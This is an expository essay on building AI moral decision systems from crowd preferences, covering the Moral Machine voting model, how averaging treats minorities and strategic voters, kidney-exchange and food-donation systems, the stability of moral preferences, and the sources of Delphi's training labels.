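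*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) proves similar results using weaker kinds of dominance, such as winning a head-to-head majority vote. It shows that many more voting rules choose the same outcome, and suggests that a designer could justify the car's decision by citing the good properties of all these rules.

This justification is weaker than it sounds, because the theorems are about the ballots of one averaged model, and the averaging has already resolved the disagreements between the real voters. In the example with five voters, every rule covered by the theorem selects Z from the averaged model's ballots but X from the five voters' own predicted ballots. Kahng and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of voting rule is a "nonissue" in the car system because of how the summary is built, and that summarising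 may have caused a significant loss of accuracy. Their own application, which involves food donations, has few voters and no emergency, so they keep the individual models, and the choice of voting rule matters.

### Testing the system against its own vote count

Noothigattu and colleagues tested learning and averaging separately. To test learning, they invented 20 voters, each with a known preference vector over ten features, and generated the voters' choices from the model. They then learned new vectors from these choices and checked whether a Borda count gave the same winner with the learned vectors as with the true ones. Each dilemma had five options, so random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The winners matched in 84.3 percent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4 percent with 100.

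These results are hard to apply to the website. With 20 features instead of ten, accuracy at 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 percent, and the Moral Machine had 23 features and only about 14 comparisons per visitor. But accuracy rose to 89.3 percent when the team doubled the number of voters to 40, and 1.3 million voters should cancel out much more random error. The model also generated the simulated voters' choices, so the test shows that the method works if people choose as the model assumes, but doesn't test whether they do.

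Nobody knows which outcomes 1.3 million people would collectively choose, so the team couldn't run the same test on the real data and could test only the averaging. For each of 3,000 dilemmas, they repeatedly picked a visitor at random and drew a ranking from that visitor's model, then applied a Borda count to the rankings. The summary model is supposed to approximate this vote, which is too slow for a car to run. It chose the same winner as the vote in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options, and this agreement fell gradually to 95.1 percent with ten.

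So cases like the five-voter example seem to be rare on the website, at least in the 3,000 dilemmas Noothigattu and colleagues tested. But they don't report how close the votes were, and when nearly everyone agrees, any sensible method will find the same winner. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), which also uses Moral Machine data, reports that randomly chosen dilemmas typically produce very similar preferences across countries, so its experiments deliberately use dilemmas that divide people.

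The percentages measure how well a fast calculation agrees with a slow one. Both use the same vectors, learned from the same clicks, so any mistake in the vectors affects both and doesn't show up in the percentages. On the MIT Media Lab's page about the project, Noothigattu and colleagues say that the system would probably make the same decision as asking all 1.3 million voters and combining their opinions. The test doesn't show this, because it never compares the system's decisions with visitors' actual choices.

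The percentages also don't measure moral correctness. Ariel Procaccia, one of the team, said in The Outline's *What would the average human do?* that, if it had to choose, the system would kill one person rather than two, a criminal rather than someone who isn't one, and a homeless person rather than someone with a home. It could do this every time and still score 100 percent, as long as the slower vote did the same.

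### What the team claimed and what it conceded

Noothigattu and colleagues doubt that society can agree on ground-truth principles, since ethicists have failed to for centuries, but argue that we can still automate ethical decisions. They describe their system's decisions as "credible", but qualify this with "arguably".

They intend the vote to be a last resort, for when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't dictate an answer. They also see it as a stopgap. Engineers could add ethical or legal principles one by one, and the vote would decide only the cases the principles left open. They think working out how to do this is the most important next step.

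This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't fit every law. Rule 9 of the German ethics commission forbids distinctions based on age or gender but doesn't specify who should be saved instead. A vote whose features include boys, girls and elderly people would fill that gap in the way the rule prohibits. The Outline noted at the time that the German guidelines would rule out the system.

Noothigattu and colleagues list limitations in the full version of their paper but not in the conference version. They regard at least some of these as faults in a first attempt rather than in the whole approach.

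They first note that visitors may know little about the dilemmas or spend too little time on them, which could make their choices inconsistent and their models poor. The team believes that averaging and voting cancel out much of this noise. This is plausible for careless clicks, which vary randomly, but not for errors that people share. The bias towards high-status characters, which mostly disappeared when people used sliders, may be one such error. The voting system learned only from the forced choices, so it would keep that bias even after averaging over a million people.

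They also concede that 14 comparisons per voter may not be enough to learn accurate models. In the food-donation project, many voters answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models were much more accurate.

Finally, they accept that people may object to the features, and ask whether a car should consider gender or profession at all when deciding who lives. They also say the features leave out too much, since they don't cover the probability or severity of injuries. The website always told visitors exactly who would die, so its data can't show how people weigh a small chance of killing one person against a larger chance of breaking another's leg.

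The paper also suggests replacing the single summary model with a few models, which could each represent a different set of voters. This might match the slow vote more closely, but the theorem wouldn't apply to a mixture of models, so the team would have to choose a voting rule after all.

Procaccia told The Outline that the system was a proof of concept for using democracy to guide AI, and that the team wasn't claiming it was ready for use. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, replied in the same article that this kind of crowdsourcing makes an AI "ethical or unethical in the same way that large numbers of people are". That seems right, and Procaccia might not disagree. He said the value of the work depends on whether you think democracy is the right approach, and he thinks it is.

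### Borrowing information from other voters

Noothigattu and colleagues point to *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) as a way to make up for the small number of comparisons. The voting system learns each visitor's weights from that visitor's comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues instead assume that visitors belong to a group, such as a country, whose members tend to have similar values.

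In their model, each person's weights are a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the group's average weights. The distribution also describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. For example, a group that values babies highly probably values pregnant women highly too. If a visitor spares several babies, the model can infer something about how they would treat a pregnant woman, even if they have never been shown one. The software estimates the group's averages and the individuals' weights at the same time, so each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights.

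Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights by replacing the characters with 18 more abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor. A female doctor's value then comes from the weights for "female" and "doctor". Kim and colleagues use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve similar to the Φ that Noothigattu and colleagues use.

They tested the model by training it on the first eight decisions in each visitor's session and having it predict the other five. The samples ranged from 4 to 128 visitors. They compared the model with three simpler ones: one set of character weights shared by everyone, one set of abstract weights shared by everyone, and separate weights for each person with no group. The group model predicted better than all three, and it improved as the sample grew. The model with separate weights, which is the most similar to the voting system's method, didn't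 improve with more visitors because it estimates each person's weights from that person's decisions alone.

The voting system lacks this kind of test, which checks predictions against people's actual choices. But the test involves at most 128 people at a time and covers predictions about individuals rather than a collective decision. Kim and colleagues leave the problem of combining people's values to Noothigattu and colleagues, whose method they call a natural complement to their own.

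Pooling would also help with the problem of large weights. The model treats weights far from the group's average as improbable, so a voter's weights can't keep growing just because their 14 answers are consistent with one another. In the five-voter example, the fifth voter's weights would probably move towards those of the other four, and X might win. This would be an improvement if that voter's answers were a fluke. But if they really had unusual values, the model would make them look more like everyone else than they are, at least until they had answered many more questions.

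Kim and colleagues also found that, in a sample of 1,727 American visitors who made 22,451 decisions, people generally decided faster when the model was more certain what they would choose. This supports the idea that a large gap in scores means an easy choice. But a person can find a choice easy without caring much about it, so the finding doesn't justify letting people with large weights count for more.

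They suggest using response times in future models, and describe an AI system that watches someone take a long time to make an "ultimately wrong decision". They say the system should infer that the person probably made a mistake. But their model contains only individuals' weights and their group's averages, and neither shows that a decision is wrong. If the system used the group's average as the standard, people with unusual values would be making mistakes by definition.

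## How averaging preferences treats a minority

In the five-voter example, averaging let one person with large weights overrule the other four. Feffer and colleagues rule this out by giving every preference vector the same length, but they find that averaging then gives a minority less influence than its size would suggest. If people answer strategically, the majority can take away the minority's remaining influence.

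### The cases two groups dispute

The model has a majority and a minority, with the minority making up a share α (alpha) of the population that is below one half. All members of a group have the same preference vector. The car multiplies the majority's vector by 1 − α and the minority's by α, adds them, and chooses the outcome that scores highest under the total. The choice depends only on the total's direction, not its length.

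You can draw a vector with two weights as an arrow on paper. Suppose the first weight is for sparing young people rather than old people, and the second is for sparing people who cross legally rather than illegally. A voter who cares only about age is an arrow pointing right. A voter who cares only about the law is an arrow pointing up, 90 degrees away. Voters whose arrows point the same way agree about everything, and voters whose arrows are 180 degrees apart agree about nothing. In between, the share of pairs of outcomes that two voters rank the same way is

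agreement = (π − angle) / π

Since π radians is 180 degrees, voters 90 degrees apart agree on half of all pairs, and voters 150 degrees apart agree on one in six.

The formula comes from subtracting one outcome's features from the other's, which gives a third arrow, the difference. Each voter has a dividing line at right angles to their own arrow. They prefer the first outcome if the difference falls on the same side of the line as their arrow, and the second if it falls on the other side. Turning a voter's arrow by 40 degrees also turns the line by 40 degrees. This creates two 40-degree wedges, on opposite sides of the centre, where the voter before the turn and the voter after it would disagree. The wedges cover 80 of the circle's 360 degrees, so if differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the two would disagree on 40/180 of pairs.

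When the two groups agree about a pair of outcomes, the average agrees with them, so Feffer and colleagues look only at the disputed pairs and ask how often the car sides with the minority. The average's arrow always lies between the two groups' arrows. The car therefore departs from the majority over a narrower wedge than the minority does, and the minority's share of disputes is the ratio of the two angles:

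share = angle from majority to average / angle from majority to minority

### What a 30 percent minority wins

Suppose α is 0.3, everyone reports their true preferences, and the groups are 90 degrees apart. The majority cares only about age and adds an arrow of length 0.7 pointing right. The minority cares only about the law and adds an arrow of length 0.3 pointing up. The total points 23.2 degrees above the majority's arrow, since tan 23.2° = 0.3/0.7, so the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of disputes. It wins only when the legal difference between the outcomes is at least 2.3 times the age difference.

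If the groups are instead 150 degrees apart, the minority still gives the law a weight of 0.5, but it also wants to spare the old, so its weight on youth is −0.87. It adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 upward and 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26 to the left, against the majority. The total is 0.44 to the right and 0.15 up, which is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow. The average therefore moves 18.8/150, or 12.5 percent, of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's.

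| Angle between the groups | Share of all pairs in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Minority's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

A 30 percent minority that nearly agrees with the majority wins nearly 30 percent of their disputes. As the groups' preferences move apart, more of the minority's weight goes to shortening the majority's arrow, which doesn't affect the car's choices, and less to turning it. The minority therefore wins a smaller share of disputes as disagreements become more common.

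Averaging is still better for the minority than an ordinary vote on each dilemma, where 70 percent of the voters would win every dispute. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a fixed bloc of 51 percent can win every decision under such a rule. Noothigattu and colleagues meant their average to stand in for a vote, so a critic who wants proportional shares has at least as much reason to object to the vote as to the average.

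### Exaggerating on purpose

In the second half of the analysis, each group can report any vector of length 1, whether or not it matches the group's true preferences. Each group wants the car to agree with its true preferences as often as possible.

When the groups are 90 degrees apart, the majority can claim that it actively wants to spare people who cross illegally by reporting an arrow 25.4 degrees below its true one. This pulls the total down by 0.3 (0.7 times the sine of 25.4 degrees), which exactly cancels the minority's upward pull. The average then points along the majority's true arrow, so the minority wins none of the cases where the groups disagree.

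The majority can keep the average pointing its own way whatever the minority reports. It needs a sideways pull of at most 0.3 to cancel the minority's, and its weight of 0.7 leaves enough forward pull to set the direction of the total. The minority, with 0.3 against 0.7, can turn the average away from the majority's reported arrow by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is 25.4 degrees here. Against a truthful majority 150 degrees away, this would raise the share of disputes decided the minority's way from 12.5 to about 17 percent.

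Feffer and colleagues then look for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where each group submits one definite report and neither could do better by changing only its own. If the average didn't point along the majority's true arrow, the majority could correct this by changing its report, so the reports wouldn't be in equilibrium. The majority therefore wins every dispute in every equilibrium of this kind.

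In equilibrium, the minority's best report is always at right angles to the majority's true view. That report is truthful for the minority at 90 degrees, but the minority at 150 degrees has to report a more moderate view than it holds and still gains nothing.

There is no equilibrium when the groups are too far apart. Suppose they are 170 degrees apart and the majority reports an arrow 25.4 degrees below its true one, as before. The minority's true arrow is then 195.4 degrees from the reported one in one direction and only 164.6 degrees in the other, so the minority does better by pulling the average round the shorter way, downwards. The majority then has to exaggerate upwards instead, the minority switches back, and the two never settle. This happens once the groups are more than 180 − 25.4 = 154.6 degrees apart. The limit is lower when the groups are closer in size. It is about 174 degrees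 for a minority of 10 percent and about 125 for one of 45 percent. The model doesn't predict who wins beyond the limit, because it leaves out groups that choose their reports at random.

### The median voter and the random voter

One alternative to the mean is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of all the voters' weights for each feature. In the two-group model no one gains by lying, and the outcome is stable. But when 70 percent of voters share one vector, the middle weight is always the majority's, so the majority wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. Feffer and colleagues accept that this might be worse than the mean. They also cite earlier work showing that in general the coordinate-wise median protects against individuals who lie, but not against groups who lie together.

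Another option is to pick one person at random and use their vector, which economists call random dictatorship. No one gains by lying, because your report matters only if you are picked, and then you want it to be accurate. The minority also gets its proportional share, because the person picked has a 30 percent chance of belonging to it.

That share is an average over many draws. If the manufacturer draws one person for the whole fleet, the minority gets either everything or nothing. If each car draws a new person for each crash, the minority wins about 30 percent of disputes over time, but two cars in identical situations may kill different people. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who find the method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked, and doubt that it suits such a grave decision. They don't endorse any rule, and suggest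 that people with conflicting values also need ways to discuss those values.

### Which results survive without the assumptions

The 26 and 12.5 percent figures depend on differences between outcomes being equally likely to point in any direction, which isn't true of real dilemmas. Suppose every disputed crash sets some children who are crossing illegally against the same number of pensioners who are crossing legally. The age difference then always equals the legal difference, so the legal difference never reaches 2.3 times the age difference, and the minority at 90 degrees wins no disputes. With a different mix of crashes it could win most of them. The 155-degree limit also depends on the mix, but the majority's power to steer the average doesn't, because a car that follows the majority's true vector agrees with the majority about every crash.

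The minority's influence also depends on the length of its voters' vectors, and Noothigattu and colleagues don't describe rescaling vectors before averaging them. If the minority's vectors were twice as long as the majority's, perhaps because its members answered more consistently, a 30 percent minority at 90 degrees to the majority would win about 45 percent of disputes.

Feffer and colleagues say that the problems they identify don't simply disappear when members of a group differ, but they don't prove it. The minority can do even worse when everyone reports their preferences honestly. If half the minority points 90 degrees to one side of the majority and half points 90 degrees to the other, the two halves cancel out, and neither wins any of its disagreements with the majority. The result for strategic reporting is more fragile, because it requires more than half the population to share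 a single vector. With three groups of 40, 30 and 30 percent, no group is sure of being able to cancel out the other two.

Voters must also know roughly where the average points and how big each group is. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that, with this knowledge, members of the majority don't need to coordinate. This seems right. Until the average reaches the majority's view, some members can still move it closer by changing their own votes, because if all of them were already shifting it as far as they could, it would have overshot.

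Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, because they were taking part in a study and had little reason to think that a car would act on their answers. They also chose between outcomes instead of reporting vectors, though they could still have misrepresented their views through their choices. The results on strategic reporting therefore don't describe the data that Noothigattu and colleagues used well, but they do show a risk for anyone who plans to collect such votes openly, since a pensioners' association or a motoring group could tell its members how to vote.

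### Averaging angles, and taking turns

Later researchers have mostly accepted the criticism and looked for a fairer rule. Whether fairness requires proportional shares at all is a separate question.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* uses voting rules that take past decisions into account. In one of them, the Method of Equal Shares, every voter starts with the same budget and pays towards each decision they approve of, so people who have often lost have more left to spend. The researchers trained a model for each country on Moral Machine answers and had the models vote. When the countries' preferences weren't already very similar, these rules spread satisfaction much more evenly than a single model trained on answers from all the countries. Noothigattu and colleagues average separate vectors instead of training a single model, so the experiment doesn't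 test their method directly. The Method of Equal Shares only works if the number of decisions is known in advance, which it wouldn't be for cars. Sequential Phragmén, another of the rules, doesn't require this. But under any rule that takes past decisions into account, a pedestrian might die in a crash that an identical pedestrian survived last week, because the rule now favours the side that lost then.

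Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives guarantees for combining rankings without any memory of earlier decisions. His Proportional Sequential Borda rule repeatedly picks the Borda winner and then reduces the weight of the voters who helped it win. A group with 30 percent of the vote gets at least 30 percent of the pairwise comparisons in the final ranking, rounded down. But a car choosing between two outcomes makes only one comparison, so the group's guaranteed share rounds down to zero.

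In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) keep the single fixed vector but replace the ordinary mean with the angular mean, the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to the voters' vectors. With two groups, the car's vector moves from the majority's toward the minority's by a fraction of the angle equal to the minority's share of voters. For a minority of 30 percent, that is 27 degrees when the groups are 90 degrees apart and 45 degrees when they are 150 apart. In both cases, an honest minority wins 30 percent of disputes.

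For any number of groups, they prove that each group agrees with the car on at least its proportional share of pairs, again assuming that differences point in every direction equally often. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts all pairs, not just disputed ones. Two groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart already agree on half of all pairs, so a 30 percent minority could lose every dispute and still get its guaranteed share. The guarantee also applies separately to each set of people with identical vectors, so if a minority's members differ slightly, each is guaranteed only their own tiny share.

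The angular mean doesn't stop people from exaggerating either. Baharav and colleagues assume that the voters' true vectors are available. If they aren't, a majority whose view is 90 degrees from that of a truthful minority can report a vector 38.6 degrees from its own, on the side away from the minority, and the angular mean will exactly match the majority's true view.

Their experiments suggest that, with honest voters, the choice of mean may hardly matter for the Moral Machine. Pairs of the 137 preference vectors they learned from its data were 21 degrees apart on average and never more than 54. The ordinary and angular means pointed in almost the same direction, and all five rules they tried treated voters about equally well. By Feffer and colleagues' formula, a 30 percent minority 54 degrees from the majority would win nearly 29 percent of disputes.

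The rules gave different results only when Baharav and colleagues kept just the two features on which the voters differed most. The worst-off voter then got 0.4 times their proportional share under the ordinary mean and 1.9 times under the angular mean, though with 137 voters a proportional share is less than 1 percent of pairs. It isn't clear that the 1.3 million visitors in the voting system agree as closely as the 137 voters' vectors do. If they do, averaging on this website does little harm to a minority that answers honestly, and the greater risk to it is that the majority may change its answers because it knows they will count.

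## Kidney exchange and food donation as narrower uses of the same idea

Two other projects used people's comparisons for narrower decisions than who dies in a crash. One used them to choose between sets of kidney transplants that would help equally many patients. The other used them to rank charities that could receive a load of surplus food.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but isn't a medical match. In a kidney exchange, these pairs trade donors. If Ann's husband can give to Bob and Bob's sister can give to Ann, both patients get a transplant. With many pairs, finding trades becomes too complex for people, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms. Most exchanges also give some patients priority, often using weights that a committee set ad hoc.

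Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried taking the weights from the public instead. They first asked 100 crowdworkers which facts about a patient a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to consider. Age came first, with 80 mentions for and 10 against, although the instructions had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour, such as drinking, and general health came next.

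The team gave each of these three features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These values make eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 crowdworkers judged all 28 pairs, choosing which patient should get a single kidney. They took seven minutes on average and earned a dollar each.

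The team pooled the answers and gave each type a score with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer type i to type j is

P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the two scores. Unlike the Moral Machine voting system, this method has no model of any individual and no vote.

| Patient | Score | Evenly spaced score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, drinks rarely, healthy | 1 | 1 |
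| 30, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, drinks rarely, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, drinks rarely, cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then picks the solution of that size with the highest total score. Suppose a patient with blood type A could swap donors with either of two patients with type B. Only one swap can go ahead, and the algorithm uses the scores to choose between them. It never gives up a transplant to help a favoured patient, because nobody asked the crowdworkers whether two patients with one profile should come before three with another.

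The team simulated five years of daily matching 20 times. The algorithm matched about 62 percent of pairs with or without the scores. It matched every type of patient at about that rate without the scores, but when it used them to break ties, it matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all the difference was among pairs who are hard to match, such as those whose patient has blood type O and can take a kidney only from a type O donor.

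### Nine times as likely, but not nine times as valuable

If 90 people in 100 would give a kidney to a young patient rather than an old one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the young patient nine times the old one's score. Noothigattu and colleagues object that this doesn't make the young patient nine times as valuable to society. They say that using such scores to measure benefit is arguably the main limitation of the kidney method.

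The objection is right, because these scores, like the weights in the car system, reflect how consistently people choose, not how much they care. If everyone thought a 30-year-old had a slightly better claim than a 31-year-old, nearly everyone would choose the 30-year-old, and the gap in scores would be very large.

Freedman and colleagues raise the same doubt about the gap between their top two types. To see whether the gap mattered, they reran the simulation with the evenly spaced scores in the last column of the table, which keep the same order. The share of each type that got a match barely changed, so they concluded that the order of the scores matters much more than their sizes.

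The sizes of the scores could still change a particular decision. Suppose one plan would save patients of the top and bottom types and another would save patients of the second and third. The first plan has the higher total with the original scores, 1.003 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total with evenly spaced scores, 1.997 to 1.993. Such cases were presumably rare in the simulation, or balanced out.

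The tie-breaking rule also prevents much worse results. The bottom seven scores add up to only 0.48, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks over seven other patients, one of each remaining type.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real kidney exchange. They say that crowdworkers may not represent the public, and that patients, donors and surgeons should take part. They also say that whoever sets the weights should be able to ask experts about things like the outlook for skin cancer in remission.

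### Twenty-three models voting on surplus food

The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue takes calls from shops and other donors with surplus food, picks an organisation to receive each donation, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Its dispatchers made these choices by hand, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but tends to favour wealthier areas, where many donors are.

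Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with the people involved to build a system that handles this trade-off. The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know where the food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

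Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. The software learned a preference vector from the answers, using the same model as the car system. Participants could then write their own scoring rules and answer more comparisons. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten decided the learned model represented them better and five chose their own rules.

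The team tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons for 14 of the participants. The learned models predicted 83 percent of answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78 percent. Half of the learned models reached 90 percent or more, but the worst managed 56 percent, little better than chance.

One man from a recipient organisation chose his own rules, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A staff member's learned model gave heavy weight to travel time, while the rules she wrote favoured recipients in poor areas. She kept the learned model because it was closer to what mattered in practice. The views the system acts on therefore depend partly on how the researchers ask for them.

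When a donation arrives, every model ranks the eligible recipients and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought that a group's voting power should depend on its role. On average they gave 46 percent to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Three staff members share 46 percent and six donors share 11, so each staff member's model counts about eight times as much as each donor's. This breaks May's requirement to treat voters equally, but the voters chose it. Their main reason was that the staff know the whole operation, which is an epistemic reason for a procedure that otherwise looks like preference aggregation.

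The system shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with reasons, and the dispatcher decides. Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 past donations. Under its recommendations, the Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 when one gets them all, fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42. The half of the organisations that received the fewest donations got about 20 percent of them instead of 5 percent. More food went to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

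This result is encouraging, but it came from a simulation. The dispatchers may have had good reasons for some of their choices, and the data may not have included those reasons. One staff member said that a computer would never know that a particular place loves peaches and makes pies with them. The team still planned to try the system in the field.

Participants mostly liked the process, and eight came to view 412 Food Rescue more favourably. The staff learned that they had overestimated how much volunteers cared about travel time. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, though she still thought the algorithm was fair. Another participant said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust the researchers. The participants had volunteered for the study and worked closely with the researchers,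 so people who only received the results might be harder to convince.

### How much the answers decided

| | Moral Machine voting system | Kidney exchange | Food donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 1.3 million website visitors | 289 crowdworkers | 23 staff, recipients, volunteers and donors |
| Comparisons per person | About 14 | 28 | 40 to 150 |
| What they knew | Who would die in an invented crash | Three facts about each invented patient | Seven or eight facts about each invented recipient, plus experience of the service |
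| What their answers decide | Who dies, if engineering and law give no answer | Which of several equally large sets of transplants goes ahead | The order of a list from which a dispatcher chooses |

The crowdworkers in the kidney study have the weakest claim to influence decisions, since most presumably had no special knowledge of transplants and no stake in the result, but their answers can't reduce the number of transplants. The food donation participants knew the service and had to live with its decisions, and a dispatcher could overrule their models. The Moral Machine visitors were not experts, and most would never encounter the car, but their answers would have had the most influence on decisions.

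### Asking the same question for two weeks

All these systems assume that people's answers reflect views they will still hold later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving crowdworkers 60 kidney choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six choices were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order so that people were less likely to notice. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three hard. Nineteen of the 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second gave enough answers to analyse.

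The measure of stability was how often a person gave their own most common answer, so it can't fall below 50 percent. It was about 99 percent for the easy choices. For the three hard choices in the second study it was 86 to 88 percent, so people departed from their usual answer about one time in seven or eight. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

The inconsistent answers don't seem to come from carelessness, because on the hard choices people took longer when they departed from their usual answer (a median of eight seconds, against six). Their answers were also less stable when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. This makes the weights harder to learn, because close calls reveal the most about them.

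Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73 to 75 percent of the time, which looks like a worryingly small gap.

The comparison exaggerates the problem, though. When the team applied the same method to imaginary people who always followed a fixed rule, models of the same person agreed only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from having too little data. The models used to compare different people were more reliable because they used data from every session. People are therefore probably more consistent than the raw figures suggest, but less consistent than the imaginary rule-followers.

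Random changes of mind mostly cancel out among a million voters, but they may not when there are 23 voters and the decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues note that their samples were small and American and that other kinds of choice might give different results. They cite earlier research in which 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, which are closer to the Moral Machine's dilemmas.

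### Rules that a weighted sum can't express

A person's opinion may be stable and still not fit the model. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans, who explained aloud which of two patients should get a kidney. Each judged three pairs of patients, two of which came from the hard choices in the repeated-question research.

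Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. One cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because she thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Suppose someone like her would choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none who would gain five more years of life. A weighted sum that matches this choice would also rank a patient with two dependents above a patient with one who would gain five more years, because it gives the second dependent as much weight as the first. She would choose the patient with one dependent, who would gain more years.

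A designer could fix this by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature, but other participants did care about the number, and some counted children only if they were young. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. A model would therefore need different features for each person, as well as different weights.

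While explaining their reasons, four participants changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, often because they wanted to know more about the patients. A survey that records only participants' choices would not capture these changes or doubts.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that weighted sums don't describe moral reasoning well, but they didn't test how well such sums predict choices. Lee and colleagues' food donation project gives some evidence for weighted sums on that measure, because they predicted participants' answers better than neural networks and decision trees did. With perhaps a hundred answers per person, a simple model that is slightly wrong can easily beat a flexible one that needs more data.

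Whether good predictions are enough depends on what the model is for. One interviewee worried that an AI wouldn't share their "thought process" and so might rank priorities differently. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful for allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight.

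## How Delphi's moral labels were made

Delphi learned from sentences paired with verdicts, whereas the car, kidney and food systems learned from people's choices between two options. For Delphi's original training, Jiang and colleagues combined five existing datasets, kept the judgments in them "as is", and converted everything to one format. The exact counts below come from *Can machines learn morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of their paper.

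| Source | What workers did | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Wrote and categorised rules about everyday conduct | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Wrote stories in which a character follows or breaks one of these rules | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Judged whether online posts were offensive or lewd | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Supplied short scenarios with a clear right or wrong answer | 20,948 |
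| Scruples | Picked the less ethical of two acts | 28,296 |

The 2025 paper rounds the first four to 1.5 million, 144,000, 28,000 and 21,000. It largely sets Scruples aside because Delphi isn't meant for comparing two acts. But the other four sources add up to 1.64 million, so the headline figure reaches 1.7 million only with Scruples included.

### Rules fit for a five-year-old

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020) supplied 87 percent of the Norm Bank. Its 104,000 situations come from two Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. On one forum, "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and on the other they post confessions.

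A crowdworker read a situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb it brought to mind. The instructions asked for the basics of social norms, as one would explain them to a five-year-old. Each rule joins a judgment to an action, for example "it's rude" and "running the blender at 5am". Workers also categorized the rules and marked whether the action was good, bad or discretionary (up to the person), whether it was legal, how strong the cultural pressure was, and how many people share the belief.

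A rule has to make sense without the post that prompted it, so it isn't a verdict on the person who wrote the post. For example, someone who asks whether they were wrong to tell a stranger at the gym to stop talking might prompt the rule that it's okay to want to exercise in peace, which doesn't settle whether they were polite about it.

Most of these labels involved no majority vote. Workers wrote 292,000 rules and produced 365,000 sets of categories. If every rule got at least one set, at most 73,000 rules got more than one, so at least 219,000, or three-quarters, got only one. The main exception is a group of 400 rules, each categorised by 50 people, which *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) uses to study how opinions vary.

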